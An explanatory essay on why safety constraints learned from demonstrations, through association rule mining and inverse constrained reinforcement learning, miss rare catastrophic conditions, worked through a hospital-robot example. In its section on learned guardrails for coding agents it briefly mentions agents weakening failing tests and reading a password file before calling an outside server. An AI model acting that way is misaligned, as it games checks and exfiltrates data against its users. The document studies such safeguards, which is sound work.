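# Why constraints mined from demonstrations can miss rare catastrophic conditions

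## How rules are learned from demonstrations, and why some dangers are rare in them

Learning constraints from demonstrations is a branch of machine learning that infers safety rules from records of behaviour, so that engineers don't have to write them by hand. A demonstration is a recorded run of a task by a person or system whose behaviour counts as acceptable, and a constraint is a rule that forbids certain states or actions, whatever reward they would bring. Many methods keep a candidate rule if enough records support it or if it helps explain them. Neither test considers how much harm the rule would prevent, so a danger that almost never appears in the records may produce no rule, however severe it is.

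Suppose a hospital has logged 10,000 runs of delivery robots, all steered by staff, and hopes to derive rules from the log so that the robots can later drive themselves. A wet floor occurs on 1 run in 50 and causes 100 units of harm if no rule covers it (a toppled trolley, some broken vials). An oxygen leak, in which a spark from a motor can start a fire, occurs on 1 run in 5,000 and causes 1,000,000 units of harm if no rule covers it. The log should hold about 200 runs with a wet floor and about 2 with a leak.

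The expected loss per run is the chance of the condition multiplied by the loss it causes. For the wet floor that is 1/50 × 100 = 2 units, and for the leak it is 1/5,000 × 1,000,000 = 200 units. The leak's expected loss is a hundred times as large, even though the wet floor occurs a hundred times as often. A hospital that could have only one of the two rules should take the leak rule, because choosing the wet-floor rule instead would lose it an extra 198 units per run on average. But anyone who ranked the rules by how often the log supports them would choose the wet-floor rule.

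### Three families of method

Pattern mining began with supermarket receipts. *Mining Association Rules between Sets of Items in Large Databases* (Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami, 1993) describes how to find rules such as "customers who buy bread and butter also buy milk". The input is a table of records, each listing the items or events that occurred together, and the output is a list of if-then rules, each with a support and a confidence. Support is the share of all records that contain both the condition and the conclusion. Confidence is the share of records containing the condition that also contain the conclusion. *Unsupervised Rare Pattern Mining* (Koh and Ravana, 2016) gives an example. If 30 percent of transactions contain item A and 27 percent contain both A and B, the rule "A implies B" has a support of 27 percent and a confidence of 90 percent. Suppose the hospital's staff slow down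 on every wet floor and back out of every room with a leak. Both rules then have a confidence of 100 percent, but the floor rule has a support of 2 percent and the leak rule 0.02 percent. The user sets a minimum support, and the method discards any pattern below it.

The same rule-mining methods have spread from shopping to safety and operations. *SQL Queries for Declarative Process Mining on Event Logs of Relational Databases* (2015) describes how process miners recover working rules from a business's event logs and use thresholds on support and confidence to separate valid constraints from invalid ones. *A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants for Anomaly Detection* derives rules from the operating logs of a water treatment plant and a water distribution system, and gets far more of them than the engineers had written. Mining can produce so many rules that some filter is hard to avoid.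 *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) reports that a standard mining algorithm run on crash records of driverless cars produced 342,153 rules before screening, and gives more attention to those with greater support.

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning instead infers constraints from what the expert passed up. Its inputs are expert runs, a known reward (quick delivery, say) and a model or simulator of the surroundings. From these it builds an unconstrained agent, which models how someone would pursue the same reward without the constraint, and compares the expert's runs with it. The output is a set of forbidden states or actions, or a function that scores how permissible each action is. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the process on a grid. The agent first heads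 straight for the goal, but the expert's path bends. The algorithm marks the region that only the agent crossed as forbidden, plans a new path, and repeats until the two paths agree. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) chooses among candidate constraints by how much each one raises the probability of the demonstrations. If the hospital's staff always steer round a storeroom on the shortest route, a method of this kind will treat the storeroom as a likely constraint.

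Some newer methods learn rules from labelled logs of software and, lately, of AI agents, meaning language models that run commands, edit files or control robots. They take logs in which reviewers have marked what went wrong, sometimes with a starting set of rules, and produce a list of rules that people can read. *AgentGuard* (Dai and Wang, 2026) condenses 461 reviewed failures of coding agents into 15 guardrails, which are written instructions that the agent receives as it works. Each guardrail gives a triggering condition, a forbidden action, any exceptions, a safer alternative and the stage of work at which it applies. One forbids weakening a failing test unless changing the test is part of the task. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from rules that experts have written. It compares these with logs that people have labelled safe or unsafe, then edits the rules using a library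 of yes-or-no properties. For example, a rule against destructive commands might gain an exception for temporary files after too many false alarms. Failure logs are not strictly demonstrations, since nobody accepts the behaviour in them, but they have an advantage here because they can contain the accident itself.

### Why people want learned rules

Imitation learning is a simpler way to use demonstrations. It trains a system to act as the demonstrator did, without stating any rules. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, maps each situation directly to an action. Liu and colleagues point out that this is fragile because one wrong prediction takes the system off the expert's path, which leads to further errors. Behaviour cloning also transfers badly to surroundings that behave differently.

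A constraint carries over to a changed reward better than a penalty does. Liu and colleagues show this with a small routing problem, given here with numbers in place of their symbols. The shortest route earns 10 but passes through a risky spot. The next shortest avoids the spot and earns 9, and the expert always takes it. A learner can explain this choice by forbidding the spot or by penalizing it by 1.5, which lowers the shortest route's reward to 8.5. Both explanations reproduce the expert's choice exactly. If the reward then changes so that the detour earns only 8, the robot with the penalty drives through the spot, because 8.5 is more than 8. The robot with the constraint still takes the detour, which is what the hospital wants when the risk is an oxygen leak.

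Writing constraints by hand is the older option, and it works until the right rule depends on circumstances. In the survey's example, the safe gap between cars at a motorway merge changes with speed, traffic and weather. Ma and colleagues observe that fixed rules for AI agents also become outdated as models, tools and prompts change, and that risk often lies in combinations of actions. For example, reading a password file may be harmless and calling an outside server may be routine, but reading the file and then calling the server can amount to theft.

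Learned rules are also appealing because people can inspect and correct them. Ma and colleagues asked ten practitioners how easily they could modify each kind of safeguard. Learned rules scored 4.83 out of 5, while a language model that sorted logs into safe and unsafe scored 2.73. The panel was small, but the gap is wide. Inspection is less reliable for rare dangers, because an auditor can find every rule on a list sensible and still not notice that one is missing, such as a rule about oxygen.

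### Where the rarity comes from

Some conditions are rare in demonstrations because they seldom occur in the world. The oxygen leak, for example, occurs in 1 run in 5,000. If the hospital logged a million runs, it would record about 200 leaks, as many as the wet floors it has recorded so far. Weiss, in *Mining with Rarity* (2004), distinguishes absolute rarity, where examples are few in number, from relative rarity, where they are few compared with everything else, and finds that both cause trouble. More logging would fix the hospital's shortage of examples, but leaks would still make up only 0.02 percent of the log, so a threshold set as a percentage would still discard them.

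Other conditions are rare in the data because skilled demonstrators avoid them. Suppose the leaks come from one storeroom with an unreliable valve, and the porters, knowing this, take the long way round on every run. The log then contains no robot in a leaking room, and a million more runs by the same porters would not add one. Sending someone in to fill the gap is also a poor option. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, note that data from constraint-breaking behaviour can be difficult or unsafe to collect in real systems. Their method instead learns from the safe runs how the system moves, generates nearby runs that would have earned more reward, and treats these as synthetic examples of what the expert must have been avoiding. The porters' log still records the longer route they took. Pattern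 mining can do little with that unless the log also notes that the route was a detour and why they took it. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning can use it, provided the storeroom really was on the shorter route.

Other conditions are rare by selection, because someone removed the runs in which they occurred. If both leak runs ended in an evacuation and the hospital deletes them as bad examples, none of the remaining 9,998 runs contains a leak.

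An appendix to Scobee and Sastry's paper covers settings where a reasonable action can, by chance, end in a forbidden state. It assumes that demonstrations respect the constraints "by the fact that they were selected to be provided". If an action leads to a forbidden state with probability *p*, a proportion *p* of the times it was taken are therefore missing from the dataset. The model accordingly sets the probability of the forbidden outcome to zero and divides the probabilities of the remaining outcomes by 1 − *p* so that they add up to one. Scobee and Sastry note that this describes how behaviour appears in the selected runs, not how the real system works.

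Selection also removes some examples of the risky action itself, multiplying its weight in the data by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the chance that the action goes wrong. If it went wrong one time in five, a fifth of its examples would be missing, and an analyst who knew the original numbers might notice. If it went wrong one time in 5,000, only 0.02 percent would be missing, and nobody would notice.

Discarding failed runs is common, and there are decent reasons for it. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) reports that most robot learning datasets are strongly biased toward successful expert runs, with failures and near-failures often thrown away or only coarsely labelled. *DiscoDemo* (2026), a system that generates robot demonstrations for imitation learning, discards every failed run and then filters the successful ones by safety signals such as the size and duration of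 contact forces. *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (2026) explains that failed runs follow a different distribution of actions from successful ones and can destabilise training. Scobee and Sastry's method requires clean data because it can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. Of the three kinds of rarity, the kind caused by discarding runs is the easiest to undo, at least if the hospital has kept the deleted runs.

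### Three ways to miss a danger

A rare danger can fail to produce any rule. Weiss reports that practitioners often find no rules for the rare class when the data is very lopsided. Scobee and Sastry saw the same outcome in a simulated grid, with 100 demonstrations and a known set of true constraints. Their algorithm did not infer a constraint that forbade moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was in the bottom right corner, so even an unconstrained agent would hardly ever have made that move, and its absence from the demonstrations was unsurprising.

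A method may also learn a rule with the wrong scope. If both of the hospital's leaks happened at night on the third floor, "stay off the third floor at night" would fit the log as well as "leave any room where the oxygen alarm is sounding", and two runs would not be enough to decide between them. Weiss attributes part of the problem to the way many learning programs choose the most general condition that covers the examples and no counterexamples. This works well for patterns with many examples and badly for patterns with few. Liu and colleagues call inverse constrained reinforcement learning ill-posed because different constraints can explain the same demonstrations equally well, and one common remedy is to prefer the smallest constraint that suffices. Language models can also write rules with the wrong scope. *AIR* (2026), a system for handling safety incidents in AI agents, used GPT-5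 to write rules that worked well overall, but some were too closely tailored to particular examples and others were too abstract to catch concrete risks. A rule with the wrong scope may be worse than a missing rule, because an auditor who checks the list for oxygen will find it there and may assume the danger is covered.

Finally, a method can learn the right rule and then prune it. Pruning is needed because real logs contain errors, and a program that kept a rule for every oddity would keep many false ones. But a real rare case is hard to tell from a recording error when each appears in only one or two records. Weiss cites a common test under which a rule must cover at least seven examples to be significant at the 99 percent level, if there are two equally frequent classes. (Seven coin tosses all come up heads about 0.8 percent of the time, and six about 1.6 percent.) The hospital has only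 two leaks, so a rule based on them would fail this test. Newer systems filter rules in other ways. Dai and Wang keep a candidate rule only if it rests on evidence in the logs, has a trigger that the agent can observe before it acts, offers a clear alternative and does not interfere with legitimate work. Their criteria do not include how bad the outcome would be. Because a pruned rule was at least learned first, a hospital that saves its rejected candidates can go back and look for the one about oxygen.

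## What a frequency threshold throws away

A hospital can recover a pruned rule only if its program formed the rule. Association rule mining usually forms no rule about a rare dangerous condition, because it drops the condition before it builds any rules.

### Counting first, rules second

*Fast Algorithms for Mining Association Rules* (Agrawal and Srikant, 1994) introduced Apriori, the best-known procedure. Apriori first finds every set of items whose support reaches the minimum. It then splits each of these sets into a condition and a conclusion, in every possible way, and keeps the rules with enough confidence.

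The program finds the sets in several passes over the data. On the first pass, it counts single items and drops those below the minimum. On the second, it combines the remaining items into pairs, counts them and drops the pairs below the minimum. It then builds triples from the remaining pairs, skipping any triple that contains a dropped pair, and continues until no larger set meets the minimum.

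Agrawal and Srikant work through an example with four transactions, {1, 3, 4}, {2, 3, 5}, {1, 2, 3, 5} and {2, 5}, and a minimum support of two. The set {2, 3, 5} appears twice, so it is kept. Items 2 and 3 appear together only in those two transactions, so the rule "2 and 3 imply 5" has a confidence of 100 percent. The rule "4 implies 1 and 3" also has a confidence of 100 percent, since the only transaction with item 4 contains both of the others. But the algorithm never computes that rule, because it discards item 4 on the first pass for appearing only once.

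The program applies the support filter first because it greatly reduces counting. Agrawal and colleagues note that counting every combination of *m* items would take 2 to the power of *m* counters, and a supermarket can stock more than 1,000 items. A set can't appear more often than any of its parts. If an oxygen alarm sounds on 2 runs and the threshold is higher, no combination that includes the alarm can pass, so the program can skip them all. Confidence, however, can rise when a condition is added. Staff might back out of a room on 1 percent of third-floor runs but on every third-floor run with an oxygen alarm, so a program that dropped "third floor" for its low confidence would lose a good rule.

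Suppose the hospital sets its minimum support at 0.2 percent, which is 20 of its 10,000 runs. Suppose staff backed out of a room on 100 runs, mostly because something was blocking the doorway. "Wet floor" (200 runs) and "backed out" (100 runs) both survive the first pass. "Oxygen alarm" (2 runs) doesn't, so the program never forms the pair "oxygen alarm and backed out" and never finds that the alarm predicts backing out with a confidence of 100 percent. An engineer who sorts the finished list by confidence to find the most reliable rules won't see this one, whatever the confidence threshold.

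Agrawal and colleagues gave two reasons for having a minimum support: statistical significance and "business reasons", meaning that a rule with little support may not be worth considering, or may be one to look at later. Hahsler (2006), in *A Model-Based Frequency Constraint for Mining Associations from Transaction Data*, explains the commercial reasoning that items sold more often bring in more sales. He notes that this reasoning fails when a few rare but expensive items earn most of a shop's money. The oxygen leak is the same kind of case, except that the rare event brings losses instead of earnings. Hahsler also observes that in typical transaction data a few items are frequent and most are not, so the problem affects most items.

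### Why more data may not help

If each run independently has a 1 in 5,000 chance of a leak, the number of leaks in a log follows the binomial distribution. The chance of exactly *k* leaks in *n* runs is C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), where *p* is 1/5,000 and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* runs out of *n*. For 10,000 runs, the expected number of leaks is 2. The chance of no leaks is (1 − 1/5,000)^10,000, or about 13.5 percent, so roughly one hospital in seven would have no leaks in its log. The chance of 20 or more leaks is about 1 in 16 trillion. Real leaks may cluster, since one faulty valve could cause several in a week, which would make 20 or more leaks less improbable but leave the average at 2.

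Whether a longer log would help depends on how the hospital states its threshold.

| Runs in the log | Leaks expected | Chance of at least 20 leaks | Runs needed to reach 0.2 percent | Chance that leaks reach 0.2 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.1 | effectively zero | 1 | 9.5 percent |
| 10,000 | 2 | 1 in 16 trillion | 20 | 1 in 16 trillion |
| 100,000 | 20 | 53 percent | 200 | effectively zero |
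| 150,000 | 30 | 98 percent | 300 | effectively zero |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | effectively certain | 2,000 | effectively zero |

If the threshold is a fixed count of 20 runs, more logging solves the problem, and a log fifteen times as long would almost certainly be enough. But the number of leaks required by a percentage threshold grows as fast as the leaks accumulate. The shortest log in the table has the best chance of meeting that threshold because it needs only one leak.

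A log can even stop yielding some rules as it grows. Lopera González, Derungs and Amft (2019), in *A Bayesian Approach to Rule Mining*, call this support dilution. In their example, a supermarket's receipts from the winter holidays yield rules about the ingredients of holiday meals, but a full year of receipts doesn't, because those purchases are a much smaller share of the total. If the hospital added 90,000 runs from an office block with no oxygen supply, the leak's share of runs would fall from 0.02 to 0.002 percent, although nothing about oxygen had changed.

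A fixed count avoids this, but many accidental combinations of everyday events would also pass, because twenty runs in a million is only 0.002 percent.

### The rare item problem and its repairs

Liu, Hsu and Ma (1999), in *Mining Association Rules with Multiple Minimum Supports*, call the choice between a high and a low threshold the rare item problem, a term they credit to a 1998 tutorial by Mannila. They object that a single minimum support treats all items as if they were about equally common. Suppose a shop wants to find the rule "food processor implies cooking pan", which has a support of 0.5 percent and a confidence of 60 percent. It has to lower its minimum support to 0.5 percent, and may then also find "bread, cheese and milk imply beer", with the same support and confidence. The second rule is useless, because customers buy all four items so often that some will buy them together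 anyway. Koh and Ravana give a graver example, in which the miner prunes the rule linking symptoms to a rare but fatal disease.

In earlier workarounds, some researchers split the data into blocks by how common the items were and mined each block separately, which made it hard to find rules that joined a rare item to a common one. Others merged several rare items into one broader item and lost the rules about each of them.

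The repair Liu, Hsu and Ma propose gives every item its own minimum support and requires a rule to meet only the lowest minimum among its items. In their example, the minimums are 2 percent for bread, 0.2 percent for clothes and 0.1 percent for shoes. The rule "clothes imply bread" has a support of 0.15 percent and fails because it needs 0.2 percent. "Clothes imply shoes" has the same support but passes because shoes lower the requirement to 0.1 percent. Separate minimums break the shortcut that made Apriori fast, since a pair can now fail while a triple containing it passes, if the third item has a low enough minimum. They therefore sort the items from lowest minimum to highest and extend sets only in that order, so that a set's requirement never drops as it grows.

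The repair works for the hospital if someone sets the minimum for "oxygen alarm" to, say, 0.01 percent. The constraint "oxygen alarm implies backing out" then has to appear in only 1 run, and it appears in 2.

Setting a minimum for each item by hand is tedious, so Liu, Hsu and Ma also offer a formula that sets it to a chosen fraction of the item's frequency, but never below a floor the user picks. In a test on data from a confidential application, with the fraction at a quarter and the floor at 1 percent, the method kept only 8.5 percent as many item sets as a single 1 percent threshold did. On an artificial dataset with a floor of 0.2 percent, it kept just under 61 percent as many. These results are good evidence that the method limits the number of patterns among common items, but weaker evidence about rare dangers, because the rarer items in the confidential dataset appeared in about 30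 of its 700 transactions, or 4 percent, which made them twice as common as the hospital's wet floors.

The formula also doesn't distinguish dangerous items from trivial ones. To catch the leak, the hospital would have to lower the floor to 0.02 percent. With the fraction at a quarter, every item that appears on fewer than 0.08 percent of runs, including a burst balloon or a lost shoe, would then get the same minimum as the oxygen alarm.

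Koh and Ravana survey many other methods for finding rare patterns. Apriori-Inverse, which Koh and Rountree devised in 2005, sets a *maximum* support and builds rules only from items below it, with a small absolute minimum to remove the very rarest. It quickly finds rare items that occur together, but it misses a rare condition with a common response. If the maximum is 0.2 percent, "backed out" is excluded because it appears in 1 percent of cases, and the leak rule is lost again. Koh and Ravana mention variants that relax the requirement. The strict form would also miss a sign of severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that they describe as a combination of raised heart rate, fever, bruising and low blood pressure, because only the low blood pressure is rare.

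Another method, RSAA, divides the support of a set by the support of its rarest item. For "oxygen alarm and backed out" this gives 0.02/0.02, or 1, the highest possible score. ARIMA starts from the rare sets that Apriori discards and grows them into every rare combination that occurs in the data, including the leak rule. MINIT finds only minimal rare sets, those whose smaller subsets are all common. In the hospital, it would find that oxygen alarms are rare but not what the staff do about them, because "oxygen alarm and backed out" contains an item that is itself rare.

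Lopera González and colleagues drop minimum support. Their program updates a degree of belief in each rule every time the rule appears, and keeps the rule if that belief does not fall. In effect, a rule passes if its condition is present on at least half of the occasions when its conclusion occurs, regardless of the size of the log. But the leak rule fails, because only 2 of the 100 runs on which staff backed out had an oxygen alarm. It would pass if staff had logged "evacuated for oxygen" as a separate event, because then the alarm would precede every case.

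### Coincidences and unnamed dangers

These methods recover rare patterns, but they also pick up coincidences, and Koh and Ravana warn that the two may be indistinguishable. Suppose the hospital's log records 200 yes-or-no facts about each run, such as whether a lift was busy, and each is true half the time. About 50 of them will be true on both leak runs by chance alone. Each of those 50 gives a rule, such as "oxygen alarm implies a busy lift", with the same support (0.02 percent) and confidence (100 percent) as the real rule.

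Other measures can separate some of these. Hahsler describes a measure called lift, which divides the number of times two things occur together by the number expected if they were unrelated. The busy lift was present on half of all runs, so its pairing with the alarm scores 2. Backing out happened on only 1 percent of runs, so its pairing with the alarm scores 100. This difference is useful, but it disappears among rare items. If a balloon burst on only one run in the log, and the robot happened to back out of a room on that run, "burst balloon implies backing out" also scores 100. Hahsler notes that other researchers have had to smooth the measure because it is noisy when counts are low.

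The number of candidates also grows very fast. A run with 15 recorded events contains 32,767 combinations of them, and with a minimum support of one run, the program has to keep them all, for every run in the log. Some filters help. Dense-Miner, another method in Koh and Ravana's survey, can require a rule to have higher confidence than every simpler version of itself. This filter would keep "burst balloon implies backing out" but drop "oxygen alarm and busy lift imply backing out", because the alarm alone predicts backing out just as reliably.

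Some rare-pattern systems deal with noise by requiring repetition. One that Koh and Ravana describe looks for suspicious use of web applications, and treats a rare pattern as suspicious only if it appears in several separate periods of observation. This is a sensible way to exclude one-off oddities, but it is still a frequency threshold. The patterns these tests count as rare are also not always very rare. In a test of a detector for attacks on wireless networks, about 500 packets were attacks and 19,500 were harmless, so about 1 packet in 40 was an attack.

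The alternative is to tell the program which items matter, by setting a minimum frequency for each item, weighting items by their value, or fixing the conclusion in advance. Koh and Ravana give the example of a doctor who asks only for rules that end in meningitis and finds a stiff neck, a rash, headaches and an aversion to light. The doctor has to name the disease but doesn't need to know its symptoms. A hospital that already worries about oxygen could do the same, and would learn from its log how experienced staff respond to an alarm. This wouldn't help a hospital that had never thought about oxygen. Hahsler says that how to choose the best minimum for each item is an open question when a database has too many items to set them by hand.

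Naming single items also fails when the danger lies in a combination. Suppose a portable oxygen cylinder is present on 5 percent of runs and a robot charges its battery near a patient on 10 percent, but staff keep the two apart, so they coincide on only 2 of 10,000 runs. Neither item is rare, so nobody would think to give either one a low minimum. With the formula that Liu, Hsu and Ma suggest, and the fraction at a quarter, the pair would have to reach 1.25 percent, or 125 runs. Adaptive Apriori, also in the survey, lets the user set a separate minimum for a particular combination of items, but someone has to think of that combination first.

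### What two sightings can prove

A hospital might replace the arbitrary minimum with a significance test and keep any pattern that is unlikely to be a coincidence. The usual measure is the p-value, the chance of a match at least this close if the two things were unrelated. Staff backed out on 100 of the 10,000 runs. If alarms were unrelated to backing out, the chance that both alarm runs would be among those 100 is 100/10,000 × 99/9,999, or 1 in 10,100, which gives a p-value of about 0.0001. A pattern seen only twice in this log can't have a lower p-value, because staff backed out on both alarm runs and the match is already perfect.

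*Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* (Llinares López, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2015) gives the general formula for the smallest attainable p-value in Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. If *n* of *N* records have the outcome and a pattern appears in *x* records, with *x* no larger than *n*, this minimum is C(*n*, *x*)/C(*N*, *x*). When *x* is much smaller than *n*, it is close to (*n*/*N*)^*x*. In the hospital, each further sighting divides the minimum by about 100. If the outcome occurred on half of all runs, each further sighting would only halve it, which is why the test that Weiss cites requires seven examples.

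A p-value of 0.0001 is significant at the usual 5 percent threshold for a single test. But a mining program tests many patterns, and Llinares López and colleagues warn that with billions of tests, millions of patterns can look significant by chance. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. Once the hospital tests more than 505 patterns, the leak rule can't pass, however well it fits. The correction is harsh, but it addresses a real problem. If the log held 10,000 different patterns that each appeared on exactly two runs, about one of them would fall entirely within the 100 backing-out runs by chance, and its figures would be identical to the leak's.

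Real studies often make far more than 505 comparisons. *Predicting heart failure onset in the general population* describes a search through combinations of up to four clinical variables, which required 470,700 tests. The researchers corrected for this by multiplying every p-value by 470,700. The same correction would raise the leak's lowest possible p-value to about 47, when it needs to be below 0.05.

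Tarone's correction softens this a little. As *Significant Subgraph Mining with Multiple Testing Correction* (2014) explains, a pattern so rare that even a perfect fit couldn't make it significant can't produce a false discovery, so it needn't count as one of the tests. Dropping such patterns leaves a less severe threshold for the rest. *Identifying statistically significant combinatorial markers for survival analysis* describes LAMP, a method Terada and colleagues built on this idea. LAMP computes the smallest attainable p-value for each level of support and sets aside the patterns that could never be significant. *Statistically Significant Pattern Mining with Ordinal Utility* (2020) notes that a program can therefore ignore any pattern that appears in too few records, which amounts to a minimum support threshold with a statistical justification.

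With Tarone's correction, the hospital no longer has to correct for patterns seen only once. The leak rule can still pass only if no more than 505 patterns appear on two or more runs. A log with 32 kinds of event has 528 single events and pairs, so even a fairly simple log could exceed that limit. Llinares López and colleagues use a more refined correction that repeatedly shuffles the outcomes among the records and measures the best match that arises by chance. This gives a fairer threshold because it accounts for overlap between patterns, but it can't reduce the smallest p-value that two sightings allow.

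Better outcome labels can make the alarm statistically significant without any more leaks. If staff had recorded "evacuated for oxygen" as a separate outcome, and it occurred only on the two leak runs, the smallest attainable p-value would be 2/10,000 × 1/9,999, or about 1 in 50 million. That would remain significant even after the heart-failure study's correction. The hospital would still have to distinguish the alarm from anything else that happened only on those two runs, which would have the same p-value.

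The 5 percent level is also a choice. Llinares López and colleagues say that researchers should set it according to the application, before they see the data. They have in mind fields such as medicine and biology, where chasing a false pattern wastes many hours of work. A false rule that sends a delivery robot out of a room does much less harm, so a hospital could reasonably accept a 50 percent chance of at least one false rule on its list. The limit for the leak would then rise from 505 patterns to 5,050, which is the number of single events and pairs in a log with 100 kinds of event.

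## What a likelihood test throws away

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning doesn't require a pattern to appear a minimum number of times, and it can learn a rule about something that never appears in the log, such as a storeroom that staff always avoid. But these methods must also distinguish constraints from things the demonstrators avoided by chance. They usually do this by checking how much better the model fits the demonstrations once the constraint is added, and a constraint about a rare danger hardly improves the fit.

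### From rewards to constraints

Scobee and Sastry assume that experts favour runs with more reward but don't always pick the best one. In their model, the probability of a run is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its reward. To add a constraint, the program sets the probability of every run that breaks it to zero, then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one.

Suppose a robot can reach a ward through a storeroom (reward 5), along a corridor (reward 4) or through the basement (reward 1). The unconstrained agent takes the storeroom on 72.1 percent of runs, the corridor on 26.5 percent and the basement on 1.3 percent. The staff take the corridor every time. Forbidding the storeroom raises the corridor's probability from 26.5 to 95.3 percent, while forbidding the basement raises it only to 26.9 percent. The program therefore forbids the storeroom. In general,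 it picks the constraint that removes the most probability from the agent's behaviour without ruling out any demonstration.

The program then updates the agent and looks for the next constraint. It adds one cell, action or feature at a time because, if it could forbid any combination at once, the best fit would forbid everything the staff never did. Scobee and Sastry prove that after *i* rounds, this step-by-step search has removed at least 1 − ((*i* − 1)/*i*)^*i* of the probability that the best set of *i* constraints could remove, which is 75 percent after two rounds and never less than 63 percent. However, the guarantee covers only probability, so the most harmful runs could be among those the search leaves in.

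### The 9.5 percent cut-off

The program stops adding constraints when the next one would improve the fit by no more than a set threshold. It measures fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how far the model's distribution of runs is from the demonstrated one. The paper doesn't give a formula for the improvement, but one follows from its equations. If a constraint removes a share *p* of the current agent's runs, every remaining run, including all the demonstrations, becomes 1/(1 − *p*) times as probable. The divergence averages logarithms over the demonstrations, so it falls by −ln(1 − *p*).

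Scobee and Sastry use a threshold of 0.1. The gain exceeds 0.1 only if *p* is more than 1 − *e*^(−0.1), or about 9.5 percent, so the program rejects any constraint that the current agent would break less often than that. Once the storeroom is closed, the agent uses the basement on 4.7 percent of runs. Forbidding the basement would gain only 0.049, so the program stops without adding that constraint. The result is the same whether the basement contains a puddle or a leaking oxygen tank.

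The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in the formula. An agent that was free to use the basement would have a 62 percent chance of avoiding it on ten runs in a row, so ten corridor runs are weak evidence of a rule. Ten thousand corridor runs would be overwhelming evidence, but the gain would still be 0.049. Scobee and Sastry chose this measure because the total probability of a set of demonstrations depends on how many there are, even if each is equally probable. They also had reason to avoid a very low threshold, since lower thresholds produced a larger share of false constraints in their simulated grid, especially with fewer than ten demonstrations. More demonstrations reduced that share, which suggests that a hospital with a long log could use a threshold well below 0.1.

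The test could instead add up the evidence rather than average it. With *N* demonstrations, the total gain in log-likelihood is −*N* ln(1 − *p*), which is close to *N* × *p* when *p* is small. A total gain of 1, which makes the demonstrations 2.7 times as probable, takes about 1/*p* demonstrations. A total gain of 3, which makes them about 20 times as probable, takes about 3/*p*.

| Constraint | Share of the agent's runs that break it (*p*) | Gain per demonstration | Passes the 0.1 threshold? | Demonstrations needed for a total gain of 1 |
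|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storeroom | 72 percent | 1.28 | Yes | 1 |
| Basement | 4.7 percent | 0.049 | No | 21 |
| Wet floor | At most 2 percent | 0.020 | No | 50 |
| Oxygen leak | At most 0.02 percent | 0.0002 | No | 5,000 |

When a condition is rare by nature, *p* can't exceed the frequency of the condition, because a robot can't drive into a leak on a run without one. The largest possible gain from the leak rule is therefore about 500 times too small to pass. Even the wet-floor rule fails, though it easily met the minimum support of 0.2 percent. In this respect, a threshold on average fit is stricter than the frequency threshold it replaces.

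The formula also explains why Scobee and Sastry's program failed to forbid the diagonal move away from the goal in the simulated grid. The gain was close to zero because *p* was close to zero.

In their other experiment, Scobee and Sastry recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot-square cells. They had already learned the walkers' reward from recordings made without the obstacle. The program found an obstacle in the middle of the floor, but it missed some of the obstacle's cells and wrongly marked three others. Scobee and Sastry explain that the cells it did find made the missed ones unlikely to be visited, and that a lower threshold might have caught them but with more false constraints. Forbidding one cell can reduce *p* for the cells behind it, which is harmless if the only way into the obstacle is through cells the program has already forbidden.

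### When chance brings the danger

Scobee and Sastry's equations are exact only when each action has only one possible outcome, but an oxygen leak happens by chance. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to random events. In this version, the agent chooses each action knowing what has happened so far but not which random events will follow.

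Suppose a leak occurs with probability *q*, whatever the robot does, and an unconstrained agent that meets one drives on with probability *v*. By their main theorem, the average gain from forbidding the agent to drive on is −*q* ln(1 − *v*). Even with *v* at 90 percent, a *q* of 1 in 5,000 gives a gain of only 0.00046, and a threshold of 0.1 is more than 200 times larger.

The total gain over 10,000 runs with two leaks, however, is 4.6, so the constraint makes the demonstrations 100 times as probable. All of that gain comes from the two leak runs. The unconstrained agent would back out of a leak only one time in ten, so each time the staff do so, the evidence for a rule grows tenfold. Two such runs are therefore decent evidence, provided the program doesn't average them with the 9,998 runs that had nothing to do with oxygen. Adding up the evidence fixes this problem, although a program that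 tests thousands of candidate constraints will still find some that score 4.6 by coincidence.

The correction for chance also removes a mistake. If the log contained no leaks, the original formula would still give the leak rule a total gain of about 1.8, because it would count the absence of robots in leaking rooms as a sign of caution. The formula of McPherson and colleagues would give a gain of zero, which is right, because staff who never met a leak had no chance to show how they would respond to one.

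McPherson and colleagues tested their program on 100 simulated demonstrations in a grid where moves sometimes slipped in a random direction. The gains shrank after the fourth constraint. The fifth was true, but the sixth was false. True constraints remained outside the area the demonstrations covered, but the program chose a cell on the edge of that area.

### Neural networks and confidence levels

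Checking every possible constraint becomes impractical when positions and speeds vary continuously. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) replace the list of candidate constraints with a neural network that scores how permissible each action is. They train it by comparing the expert's runs with runs sampled from an agent that obeys the network's current constraints. They also add a penalty to keep the network from forbidding more than it has to.

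This removes the 9.5 percent cut-off, but the network can learn only from runs that appear in the samples. Even if the simulator produces leaks at the right rate, a batch of 1,000 simulated runs has an 82 percent chance of containing none, and many simulators wouldn't produce leaks at all. Anwar and colleagues illustrate their method with a lion that occupies the shorter of two bridges in the real world but is missing from the simulator. The agent keeps crossing that bridge and the expert never does, so the network learns to avoid it. This works because the lion is always there. If it came only one day in 5,000, the expert would use the shorter bridge on all the other days, and a network with no information about lions would have to treat the bridge as safe.

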